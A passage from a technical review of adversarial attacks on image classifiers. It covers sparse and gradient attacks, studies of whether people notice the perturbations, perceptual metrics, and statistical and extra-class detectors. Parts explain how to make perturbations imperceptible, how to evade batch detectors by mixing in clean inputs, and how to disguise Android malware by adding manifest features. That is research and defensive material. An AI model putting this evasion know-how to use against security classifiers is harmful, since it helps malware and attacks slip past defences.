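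ℓ(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack minimises this count together with a loss that is zero once the network gives a wrong answer.

After each step, the attack also resets to zero any change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises if the image currently fools the network, so that the attack changes fewer features, and falls otherwise. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes, and the attack doesn't score pairs of features.

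Cinà and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per image on an A100 graphics card. The ranges below cover two MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks.

| Images | Median features changed | Seconds per image | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9–16 | 0.31 | 0.04 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 11–32 | 0.42–1.41 | 0.7–1.9 GB |
| ImageNet | 3–23 | 1.18–5.72 | 0.8–3.2 GB |

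The attack eventually succeeded on every image. It spends most of its time shrinking perturbations that already work, so stopping early makes it much faster. When it was allowed to stop as soon as it succeeded with no more than 100 changed features, it fooled an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 on 99.7% of images and took 0.06 seconds per image. FastJSMA was about eight times faster on the same type of network but succeeded on only 55% of images, while changing up to 196 pixels with three colour values each. The graphics cards and test images differed, but those differences can't explain such a wide gap in success rates.

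Memory is still a problem for some newer attacks. VFGA, which Cinà and colleagues tested, searches through combinations of features and needed more than 40 GB on ImageNet at the normal batch size.

σ-zero looks for the smallest number of changes, whereas many robustness tests fix the number of pixels and ask how often an attack succeeds. The standard for such tests is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them works. With 10,000 steps each, it costs up to 70,000 forward-pass units per image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, replaces the three with a single attack called GRS that costs 30,000 units. On CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three attacks run in full. In 17 of 18 main comparisons, it was either stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it.

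GRS, the pixel-swapping attack from the section on digits, uses the gradient to suggest swaps and an extra forward pass to check whether each one helps. The GRS paper gives a simplified example in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels must include ten of the useful ones to succeed. If the gradient gives no information, an attack that accepts every change should succeed at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps.

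The check is especially valuable on photographs. On two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the gradient predicted that changing any of the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels would bring the network closer to a mistake, but on average changing them moved it slightly further away. FastJSMA was tested on an ordinary network, where the ranking may be better, but an attack that ranks pixels once and doesn't check them would not catch such errors.

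On nine CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero and another gradient-based attack left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as sparse-AutoAttack did. Cinà and colleagues had found σ-zero stronger than the individual attacks in sparse-AutoAttack in almost every test. The disagreement is probably due in part to how changes are counted. σ-zero tries to change as few colour values as possible, while the later tests count pixels, so changing all three colour values of a pixel counts as one change.

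All these attacks make more passes through the network than the saliency-map attack does on a digit, but they scale to photographs because the work in each step grows roughly in proportion to the size of the image, not to its square. σ-zero runs up to 1,000 backward passes and GRS up to 10,000. The saliency-map attack runs 160, or 32 with the combined derivatives, and the gradient-sign attack runs one.

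## What people see in the altered images

People can usually still read a digit after either attack, but at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use on digits, they can also see that something is wrong with it. On photographs, the gradient-sign attack can work with changes too faint to see. How visible the changes are therefore depends on the picture and the step size as well as the attack.

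### Reading the altered digits

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues showed digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Some people saw unaltered digits, some saw digits with varying numbers of white pixels added, and some saw digits whose pixels had changed by varying amounts.

| Images | Judged to be a digit | Named correctly |
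|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels brightened by 1 | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels brightened by 1 | – | 71% |
| Pixels changed by amounts from −1 to +1 | 96% | 95% |

In the last row, people did about as well as with unaltered digits when each chosen pixel changed by 0.7 or less. Full-size changes lowered their accuracy to about 90%, whether the pixels became brighter or darker. The three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, which adds up to more than the 349 participants, so some people probably joined more than one group.

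The average successful attack changes about 4% of the pixels, so most of the altered digits stay readable. The 71% figure combines all digits with more than 14.29% of their pixels changed, so it doesn't show how quickly digits become unreadable above that level.

Papernot and colleagues also wrote that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". Their experiment doesn't support this, because neither question was about the perturbation. Someone who sees a 7 covered in white specks and answers "7" gets the same score as someone who sees no specks. They may have meant only that the specks don't mislead people, since they went on to say that people still classify the digits correctly.

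Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, repeated the reading test and added a control. They ran the saliency-map attack on 75 digits, and it succeeded on 68. A member of the team also edited all 75 by hand, changing as few pixels as possible while trying to fool both people and the network. Separate groups, 201 people in total, then named the digits.

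| Version | Average share of pixels changed | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 95% |
| Saliency-map attack | 4.90% | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 4.48% | 3% |

The difference between 95% and 97% is not statistically significant. The hand-edited digits had slightly fewer changed pixels than the digits altered by the attack, yet almost nobody read them as the original digit. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor measure of whether an image is still recognisable. A person can redraw a stroke with a few pixels, while the attack mostly scatters its changes.

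Sharif and colleagues found the same problem with L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10 pictures. They used repeated-step attacks to make two perturbations of each size, one designed to preserve the picture's structure and one designed to damage it. At an L2 of 6, people named 89% of the pictures correctly with the structure-preserving design and 57% with the damaging one. At an L∞ of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%, compared with 91% for unaltered pictures. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can therefore make a tiny colour picture harder to recognise even when it is designed to preserve structure.

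In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues compared the two attacks, with 300 people for each. Participants named single digits and judged whether pairs of images showed the same digit.

| Task | Saliency-map attack | Gradient-sign attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an unaltered digit | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Naming an altered digit | 94.2% | 82.7% |
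| Matching an altered digit to its original | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Telling an altered digit from one of the class the network chose | 99.7% | 94.8% |

The gradient-sign attack made digits harder to read than the saliency-map attack did, but its perturbations were also much larger. Harding and colleagues chose the most heavily altered digits, whose perturbations had an average L1 size of 296 for the gradient-sign attack and 54 for the saliency-map attack. An L1 of 296 over 784 pixels is an average change of 0.38 per pixel, so most of the gradient-sign digits probably had a step size close to 0.4. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a reading test for their smaller step of 0.25, but readability at that size is probably better than 82.7%.

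### Noticing that something has changed

Harding and colleagues also asked people to rate the similarity of two images from 0 to 10. For saliency-map digits paired with their originals, the rating fell by 0.021 for each unit of L1. At that rate, a digit with an L1 of 100 would score about 1.8 points lower than one with an L1 of 14. The size of the perturbation had no significant effect on whether people could name the digit. People evidently saw the specks and had some sense of how many there were, but still read the digit correctly.

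Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) had the same impression. In *When Not to Classify*, they called the saliency-map attack's specks "quite visible" in the published pictures and described the gradient-sign attack as less perceptible. The common summary suggests the opposite. They judged by eye and did not run a test.

How visible the change is depends largely on the step size. The perturbation in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda photograph moves each colour value by about one level out of 255. In a digit image, ε = 0.25 is about 64 levels, which is enough to turn black background pixels dark grey.

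In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. They showed people a photograph and let them gradually strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. For a gradient-sign perturbation of the panda photograph, the threshold was 4 levels. The original panda example is well below that, while a step of 64 levels is 16 times the threshold. A step below the threshold can still halve a model's accuracy, as Kurakin and colleagues found with a step of 2 levels on Inception v3.

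Sen and colleagues also tested changes to a single colour value in a photograph. In about half of these trials, people gave up without noticing the change, even after the value had moved by 128 levels. A single altered pixel can therefore go unseen in a large photograph, but the saliency-map attack changes dozens of pixels, usually in much smaller images.

Researchers have also tested whether people notice other attacks that limit the largest change, with mixed results. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether individual bird photographs were altered. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers tried to pick the altered photograph from a pair of faces. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained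 Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean".

| Test | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Altered images that people spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Single bird photographs | 1 | Very few |
| Single bird photographs | 4 | More than half |
| Single bird photographs | 8 | Over 80% |
| Pairs of face photographs | 4 | No better than chance |
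| Sorting 50 images | 8 | 27.4% |
| Sorting 50 images | 16 | 42% |

The bird test may have been easier because people saw five versions of each photograph, including the original, and could learn what to look for. The attacks also produce different patterns. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports another test, in which ten people looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% from each of two others. All 40 images were altered, so these percentages compare the attacks' visibility but don't measure how often people would notice each one. Still, perturbations with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in visibility.

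### With and without the original

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it helps to have the original for comparison. The study collected 1,526 responses, mainly from computer science students, on 20 attacks. The attacks included the gradient-sign attack with a step of 8 levels but not the saliency-map attack. One group compared each altered image with its original, another had only a few ordinary images from the same collection for reference, and a third had none.

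The gradient-sign attack belongs to a class of noise-like attacks. People noticed 62% of the alterations in this class when they had the original image and 49% when they had only ordinary examples. They probably noticed the gradient-sign attack more often than these averages, since its perturbations were the largest in the class by L1.

False alarms rose as the reference images became less helpful. People wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images when they could compare them with the originals, 12% with ordinary examples and 24% with no references. Without references, they wrongly flagged 49% of ordinary images of digits on patterned backgrounds. Many small images look odd before any attack, so without a reference it is hard to tell an attack from a poor picture.

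People can miss an alteration when they don't have the original, even if it is obvious in a side-by-side comparison. They spotted an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it.

In this study, the attacks most similar to saliency-map perturbations added a small, high-contrast patch. They changed about 6% of the pixels on average, and people noticed them 93% of the time when shown the original alongside and 89% of the time when shown only ordinary examples. Saliency-map attacks change scattered pixels rather than a solid patch, but the result suggests that people may notice an attack even if it changes few pixels.

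Careless answers are a common problem in such tests. Liu and colleagues gave up on Mechanical Turk after workers called image pairs different about half the time, whether the images were identical or completely unlike. Sen and colleagues excluded 26 of their 68 participants for failing attention checks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing how visible attacks are, includes six such checks among 106 images. Careless answers are less of a concern in the 2015 digit study, because people guessing among ten digits would be right only about 10% of the time.

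### Why texture hides changes and smooth areas reveal them

The eye is sensitive mainly to differences between neighbouring parts of a picture. In foliage or gravel, neighbouring pixels may already differ by dozens of levels, so raising or lowering each by a few more looks like part of the texture. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, and the same change shows up as grain. Liu and colleagues found that noise-like attacks were harder to spot in photographs with complex content, while nearly every kind of attack stood out on digits with clean backgrounds. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) describes a method that puts the perturbation in visually complex regions for this reason.

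Changes to MNIST digits are hard to hide. A white pixel on the black background differs from its neighbours by the full range of brightness, and researchers often enlarge the images for viewers, which turns each pixel into a visible square. A gradient-sign step of 0.25 is also easy to see, but it produces a grey pattern across the background instead of bright specks.

Concentrated changes can also look worse than their average size suggests. In a test reported in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), 775 people gave 39,680 ratings of how much altered images had deteriorated. They rated perturbations concentrated in small areas as worse than a type they found almost invisible.

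Careful placement can prevent this. *IAP* (2025) describes a patch attack that considers human perception when choosing where to put the patch and what to change within it. In a test, 28 people correctly identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary patch attack. The saliency-map attack does not consider human perception.

### Measures that try to match perception

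None of the four size measures depends on where the changes are. Moving a perturbation from foliage to sky leaves L0, L1, L2 and L∞ the same, but makes it much easier to see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to account for this by comparing two images one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which shows how closely the two patterns match. The constants c and d are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all its windows.

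Suppose an attack adds random-looking noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 8 levels. The average brightness stays the same, so the first fraction is 1. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the second fraction is 0.0809/0.0818, or 0.99. In a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 0.0011/0.0020, or 0.55. The same noise therefore lowers SSIM far more in the flat window. Changing one pixel to white in an all-black 7×7 window lowers the score to less than 0.01.

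Another measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to fit human judgements. It can capture patterns that SSIM's simple statistics miss. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that using network features to measure perceptual distance is difficult because, as adversarial examples show, two images that look the same to people can produce very different features in a network.

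Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested how well such measures predict human ratings. They made 360 altered images from 12 ImageNet photographs, using six attacks at five strengths each. The six included the gradient-sign attack, with step sizes from 0.002 to 0.4, but not the saliency-map attack. Eighteen people compared each image with its original and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The table compares these results with those of Liu and colleagues. A value near 1 means the measure ranks the alterations in nearly the same order as people.

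| Measure | Fezza: ratings beside the original | Liu: all attacks, beside the original | Liu: noise-like attacks, ordinary examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.92 | −0.16 | 0.74 |
| L1 | – | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| L2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| L∞ | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | – | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that the L measures are unsuitable, but in their own data L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM. The best measure they tested, MAD (most apparent distortion), reached 0.97, barely ahead of L2. L∞ did much worse in their data, probably because it ignores how many pixels change by less than the maximum. The 0.05 in the last column is less informative because most of those attacks had the same limit of 8 levels, so L∞ barely varied between them. L0 fails across all of Liu and colleagues' attacks because the patches change few pixels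 but are easy to see.

Sen and colleagues ranked the measures in almost the opposite order. They reasoned that if a measure matched perception, it would give the same value whenever people first notice a change, whatever the pattern. They tried ten patterns on each photograph and divided the largest value at this threshold by the smallest, so a perfect measure would have a ratio of 1. For the panda photograph, L∞ did best with a ratio of 14. The ratio was 143 for L2, about 28,000 for a distance based on SSIM and about 74,000 for L1. Distances based on a network's internal responses had ratios of around 500.

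The disagreement makes sense given the patterns they used. All six of Fezza and colleagues' attacks can spread changes widely, while Sen and colleagues' patterns ranged from one colour value to all 268,203 in the photograph. A single changed pixel barely affects a measure that averages over the whole image, even when the pixel is bright enough to see. Because the gradient-sign attack makes widespread changes and the saliency-map attack makes sparse ones, a better SSIM score for one of them would be weak evidence that people find it harder to notice.

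SSIM can also be a poor guide to whether an image is recognisable. When Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's, the result scored 0.95, while adding noise to the original photograph gave 0.87. A picture of a horse that had only been slightly shifted or rotated scored 0.36.

Puccetti and colleagues give several image-quality scores for the two CIFAR-10 examples whose L sizes are listed earlier, and the saliency-map attack does better on all of them. For example, its altered image has a spatial correlation of 0.96 with the original, compared with 0.80 for the gradient-sign attack. But its largest change is about 46 levels, while the gradient-sign attack's is about 8. Whether people would notice the difference depends on whether the most heavily changed pixels are in a textured or a smooth area.

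## Statistical tests and an extra output class for adversarial inputs

Software can compare a whole batch of inputs with a model's training data, which may expose changes that people would miss in a single image. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on both attacks. They also gave the model an extra output for flagging single inputs. Papernot and McDaniel were on the team, which used three kinds of data:

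- **MNIST**, the handwritten digits.
- **DREBIN**, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each feature is 1 if the app has some property, such as permission to use the camera, and 0 if it doesn't. Grosse and colleagues cut the 545,333 features to 955.
- **MicroRNA**, a medical dataset of 3,966 serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. They kept the five most useful measurements.

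### The argument from misclassification

A distribution describes how likely each input is. Among handwritten 7s, for example, slanted strokes are common and a grey haze over the background is very rare. A classifier learns an approximation of this distribution from its training examples. Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs can't follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then classify them correctly. They conclude that a statistical test should detect the difference, given enough inputs.

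A misclassified input doesn't prove this. Their own digit network got 0.8% of ordinary test digits wrong, and nobody had altered those. The argument works better with error rates, because a classifier should make mistakes equally often on two sets of inputs from the same distribution, apart from chance. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove an inequality of this kind for two classes, assuming that the attack leaves the true class unchanged:

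adversarial error rate ≤ ordinary error rate + d

Here d measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of ordinary inputs and 90% of adversarial ones, d is at least 0.89.

Even so, a test may not detect the difference. A defender can't measure the error rate on new inputs without knowing their correct labels, so the test has to use something else, such as the pixel values, and the inequality doesn't show how much those will differ. A different distribution also doesn't have to mean an attack, since the ordinary digits that the network got wrong would have an error rate of 100% if collected into one set.

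### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, then measures how unlikely the observed difference between them would be if that were true.

Grosse and colleagues measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Any function that turns an image into a number, such as the brightness of its top half, has an average over each set. If the distributions are the same, the two averages should be close for every function. The MMD is the largest gap between averages that any function f in a chosen family can produce:

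MMD = max over f of |average f(x) − average f(y)|

where x stands for inputs from one set and y for inputs from the other. A kernel makes it unnecessary to try the functions one by one. It is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the L2 distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. For the family of functions that goes with a kernel, the largest gap depends only on average similarities:

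MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two ordinary digits, 0.48 between two altered digits, and 0.44 between an ordinary digit and an altered one. MMD² is then 0.50 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.10. If the attack had changed nothing, the three averages would be nearly equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

Whether an MMD of 0.10 is large depends on the data and the number of inputs, so the test uses bootstrapping to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The program mixes the two sets, splits the inputs at random into two new sets and computes the MMD again. Any difference between the new sets is due to chance. The program repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of repeats in which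 the MMD is at least as large as the original one. Grosse and colleagues used 10,000 repeats, so if 120 of them reached the original value, the p-value would be 0.012. They rejected the null hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.05. As expected, this threshold produced false alarms on about 5% of ordinary batches.

### How many inputs the test needs

Before running the test, Grosse and colleagues measured the MMD between sets of 1,000 digits.

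| Change to the digits | MMD from the training digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.14 |
| Gradient-sign attack, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 |
| Gradient-sign attack, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Blur | 1.021 |

The saliency-map attack barely raises the MMD, while blurring raises it more than either attack. A high MMD therefore shows that the inputs have changed, but not that someone has attacked the model. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about all tests of this kind. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) discusses the MMD as a way to detect ordinary changes in malware over time.

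Grosse and colleagues then looked for the number of adversarial inputs at which the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 random trials. The perturbation size is in brackets.

| Data | Gradient-sign attack | Saliency-map attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 (ε = 0.275) | 100 (16 pixels) |
| DREBIN | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 50 (2 features) |
| MicroRNA | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 10 (3 features) |

Every reported minimum batch size is 10, 50 or 100, so the tests probably covered only a few sizes, and the true minimum may be lower. Even with 500 digits, the test did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average.

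On digits, the gradient-sign attack was easier to detect, but its perturbations were also larger than the saliency-map attack's. If it altered 56% of the pixels, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, its L1 size was about 121 and its L2 size about 5.8. Turning 16 pixels white gives an L1 size of at most 16 and an L2 size of at most 4. On the MicroRNA data, the saliency-map attack was easier to detect, probably because it changed three of only five features.

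Grosse and colleagues also compared the altered digits with training digits of a single class. The test needed 50 saliency-map digits instead of 100 when they used each digit's original class, but it still needed 100 when they used the class that the network chose. They write that the chosen class generally works better, but their table doesn't support this for digits. A defender knows only the chosen class, so the reduction to 50 would be hard to achieve in practice.

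MNIST may also be an unusually easy dataset for such tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that its border pixels are nearly always black. A gradient-sign step that brightens them should therefore stand out. When Gao and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with steps of 6 to 20 levels out of 255, it failed to detect the gradient-sign attack. They blame the plain Gaussian kernel, which weighs all pixels alike, and the failure to tune σ. They also warn that adversarial inputs may not be independent, for example if an attacker makes several from one photograph. The p-values are then unreliable and false alarms become more common. Their own version, which compares responses in the network's second-to-last layer instead of pixels, detected the attacks much more often.

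### Why the test can't judge a single input

You can tell almost nothing about a distribution from one input. A 7 that looks unlike other 7s could be an attack or odd handwriting. Grosse and colleagues tried the statistical test and some simple rules for spotting outliers on single inputs, but found that many of these methods couldn't handle data with so many features.

The test doesn't identify which inputs in a flagged batch are adversarial, and an attacker can hide a few among many ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how mixing in ordinary images affects Gao and colleagues' version of the test, using batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images and PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255. The test flagged 83% of batches in which every image was adversarial and 34% when two-fifths of the images were ordinary. When four-fifths were ordinary, it flagged 5%, which is no higher than the false alarm rate.

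Smaller batches are also harder to judge, although newer tests do better. Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29% of batches of ten adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues' test flagged all such batches by comparing how spread out the network's responses are and how much they vary when random noise is added to the images.

### Adding a class for adversarial inputs

To flag single inputs, Grosse and colleagues gave the digit network an eleventh output. The method has four steps:

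1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Attack it to make adversarial versions of the training images.
3. Train a new network on the original images with their usual labels and the altered ones labelled as adversarial, with two originals for every altered image.
4. Attack the new network, using test images.

An attacked image can then end up in the extra class (detected), in its true class (recovered) or in a wrong class (error). Only an error is a success for the attacker. These are the results for digits, with each network trained on the same type of attack that it faced in the test:

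| Attack on digits | Detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Gradient-sign, ε = 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Gradient-sign, ε above 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Saliency-map, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

The extra class wrongly flagged about 0.5% of ordinary digits. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

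The comparison may exaggerate how easy the gradient-sign attack is to detect. An untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true class, so it may push the image straight into the extra class. Grosse and colleagues aimed the saliency-map attack at the most likely wrong digit and never at the extra class. Their transfer experiments help check the effect of attacking the new network directly, because the attacker used a substitute without the extra class. The network then detected all gradient-sign digits at ε = 0.275 and 97% of saliency-map digits. The gap between the attacks was much smaller, with error rates of 0% and 2.7%.

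Carlini and Wagner also detected nearly all examples of both attacks when they reimplemented the method. But their own stronger attack always succeeded when they aimed it at the network with the extra class.

### Larger perturbations are easier to detect and harder to undo

On digits, the network detected nearly all adversarial images at the step sizes in the table, so smaller steps show the effect of perturbation size more clearly. With a step of 0.1 in the same transfer experiment, the network detected 56% of the images, recovered the correct class for 43% and misclassified 1.6%. A low detection rate for small perturbations can therefore be harmless, because the network may still classify the undetected images correctly.

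The change is more gradual in the MicroRNA results. In the table below, the attacker made gradient-sign examples on a logistic regression with an extra class and used them against two other models. Here ε is scaled to how much each measurement varies.

| ε | Network: detected | Recovered | Error | Logistic regression: detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21.5% | 76.3% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 81.3% | 3.8% |
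| 0.4 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 1.3% | 59.8% | 35.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 93.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 74.5% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.8 | 94.2% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 55.8% | 6.0% | 38.2% |
| 1.0 | 94.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 38.6% | 4.3% | 57.1% |

As ε increases, the network detects more adversarial inputs but recovers the true class of fewer. A small perturbation leaves the input close to the original, where the true class is still the most likely output. A larger one moves it into a region where most of the training examples were adversarial.

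Logistic regression follows this pattern only up to ε = 0.6, after which detection falls and errors rise sharply. When Grosse and colleagues attacked it directly at ε = 1.0, it detected only 6.7% of the examples and misclassified 87.2%. They attribute the decline to the model's limited capacity. Limited capacity could have this effect because each class's raw score changes at a constant rate as an input moves in a straight line. The extra class's score may exceed the true class's at first, but if a wrong class's score is rising faster, it will eventually exceed the extra class's. A network with a hidden layer can avoid this because its decision boundaries can bend.

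This part of the MicroRNA experiment excludes the saliency-map attack because only 40% of its examples fooled the model in the first place.

### Training on one attack and testing on the other

A defender may not know which attack to expect, so Grosse and colleagues also trained the extra class on one attack and tested it on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Detected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
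| Saliency-map | Gradient-sign, ε = 0.1 | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| Saliency-map | Gradient-sign, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% | 2.95% |
| Saliency-map | Gradient-sign, ε = 0.4 | 98.45% | 1.33% |
| Saliency-map | Gradient-sign, ε = 0.6 | 99.58% | 0.29% |
| Gradient-sign | Saliency-map, up to 80 pixels | 9.63% | 90.37% |

Training on saliency-map examples protected the network against all but the smallest gradient-sign steps, but training on gradient-sign examples gave almost no protection against the saliency-map attack. Grosse and colleagues suggest that gradient-sign examples lie in a separate region, away from ordinary digits, and that saliency-map examples lie between the digit classes. As evidence, they note that a network trained on saliency-map examples put many of the ordinary digits it misclassified into the extra class, whereas one trained on gradient-sign examples did not.

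It is also possible that the network learned simple visual cues. A network trained on images with a grey haze over the background could learn to detect haze but not white specks. The saliency-map training examples had up to 200 changed pixels in varying places, so the network may have learned from them to treat background marks in general as signs of an attack.

The poor result in the last row supports an objection by Serban and colleagues that the method needs examples of an attack in advance and remains vulnerable to new attacks. They also doubt that results from small models with few classes carry over to larger ones. Later researchers have kept the extra class but changed the training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) describes using worst-case perturbations to train networks to classify and to abstain at the same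 time. An altered image counts as correctly handled if the network either gives its true class or abstains.

### Malware and binary features

The extra class was much less effective on DREBIN. The saliency-map attack fooled the malware classifier more than 99.9% of the time with or without it, but the extra class raised the average number of features the attack had to change from 2.3 to 5.8. Grosse and colleagues report this in their summary as an increase of "more than 150%", which amounts to three or four more features out of 955.

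The extra class did stop a less efficient version of the attack. That version originally changed 6.6 features on average, but after training it failed even when it changed 90. Grosse and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations give the network more to learn from, which would also explain the better results on digits.

In transfer attacks on DREBIN, the malware classifier detected 98.6% of the saliency-map examples and misclassified 0.8% when the attacker's substitute model had no extra class. When the substitute had one, detection fell to 47.1% and misclassification rose to 35.8%.

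The gradient-sign attack is a poor fit for binary features. Adding 0.6 to a feature that can only be 0 or 1 produces an impossible value, which a simple check would catch in a single input, without a statistical test. Rounding doesn't help much, because it cancels any step below 0.5, while a larger step flips every feature whose gradient points toward the other value. About 92% of gradient-sign examples fooled the classifier both before and after the extra training, but a real app could not have produced them.

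The saliency-map attack changes each selected feature by its full range, as binary features require. Every change then has a size of 1, so changing fewer features gives a smaller perturbation by L0, L1 and L2, while L∞ stays the same.

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, only added features to an app, since removing one might break it. They added at most 20, all in the manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests. Because they used probabilities instead of raw scores, the saliency map's two conditions became one, so the attack could rank features by a single derivative and add them one at a time.

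Under these limits, the attack disguised 35% to 84% of the malware that the various networks had previously caught, adding 10 to 18 features on average. The 2017 experiments were run without the limits to test the defence against a stronger attacker, so a real malware author would probably need to change more features than the 2.3 reported there.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the attack, adding at most 25 features and removing none. The attack succeeded 33% of the time on a version of DREBIN with 500 features. On another malware dataset, it succeeded every time and added 13.6 features on average.

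## Detectors tested on both attacks with the same images

Neither attack is always easier for software to detect. Grosse and colleagues found the gradient-sign attack easier to catch on handwritten digits, but several later tests on small colour pictures found the opposite. The ranking can also reverse on a single network when the detector computes a different score.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

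In the 2015 experiments that introduced the saliency-map attack, researchers also found a simple way to detect it. They added up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and the total was always higher for altered digits than for ordinary ones. However, they saw no reason to assume that this would hold for other data.

For a rough comparison of the two attacks on this cue, suppose the image is entirely black and only pixels that share a side count as neighbours. A white pixel differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so it adds 4 to the total, and 32 isolated white pixels from the saliency-map attack add 128. A gradient-sign step of 0.25 with random signs brightens about half of the pixels to 0.25, and clipping leaves the rest at 0. A 28×28 image has 1,512 pairs of neighbours, and about half of them (756) then differ by 0.25. Each of these pairs adds 0.25²,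 or 0.0625, so the total rises by about 47.

Under these assumptions, the saliency-map attack is easier to detect until the gradient-sign step reaches about 0.41. This threshold may differ for real digits, where a white pixel that touches a stroke on one side adds only 2 to the total, and one that touches white pixels on two sides adds nothing. The signs of neighbouring gradients may also agree more often than they would by chance, which would make the gradient-sign pattern smoother and lower its total.

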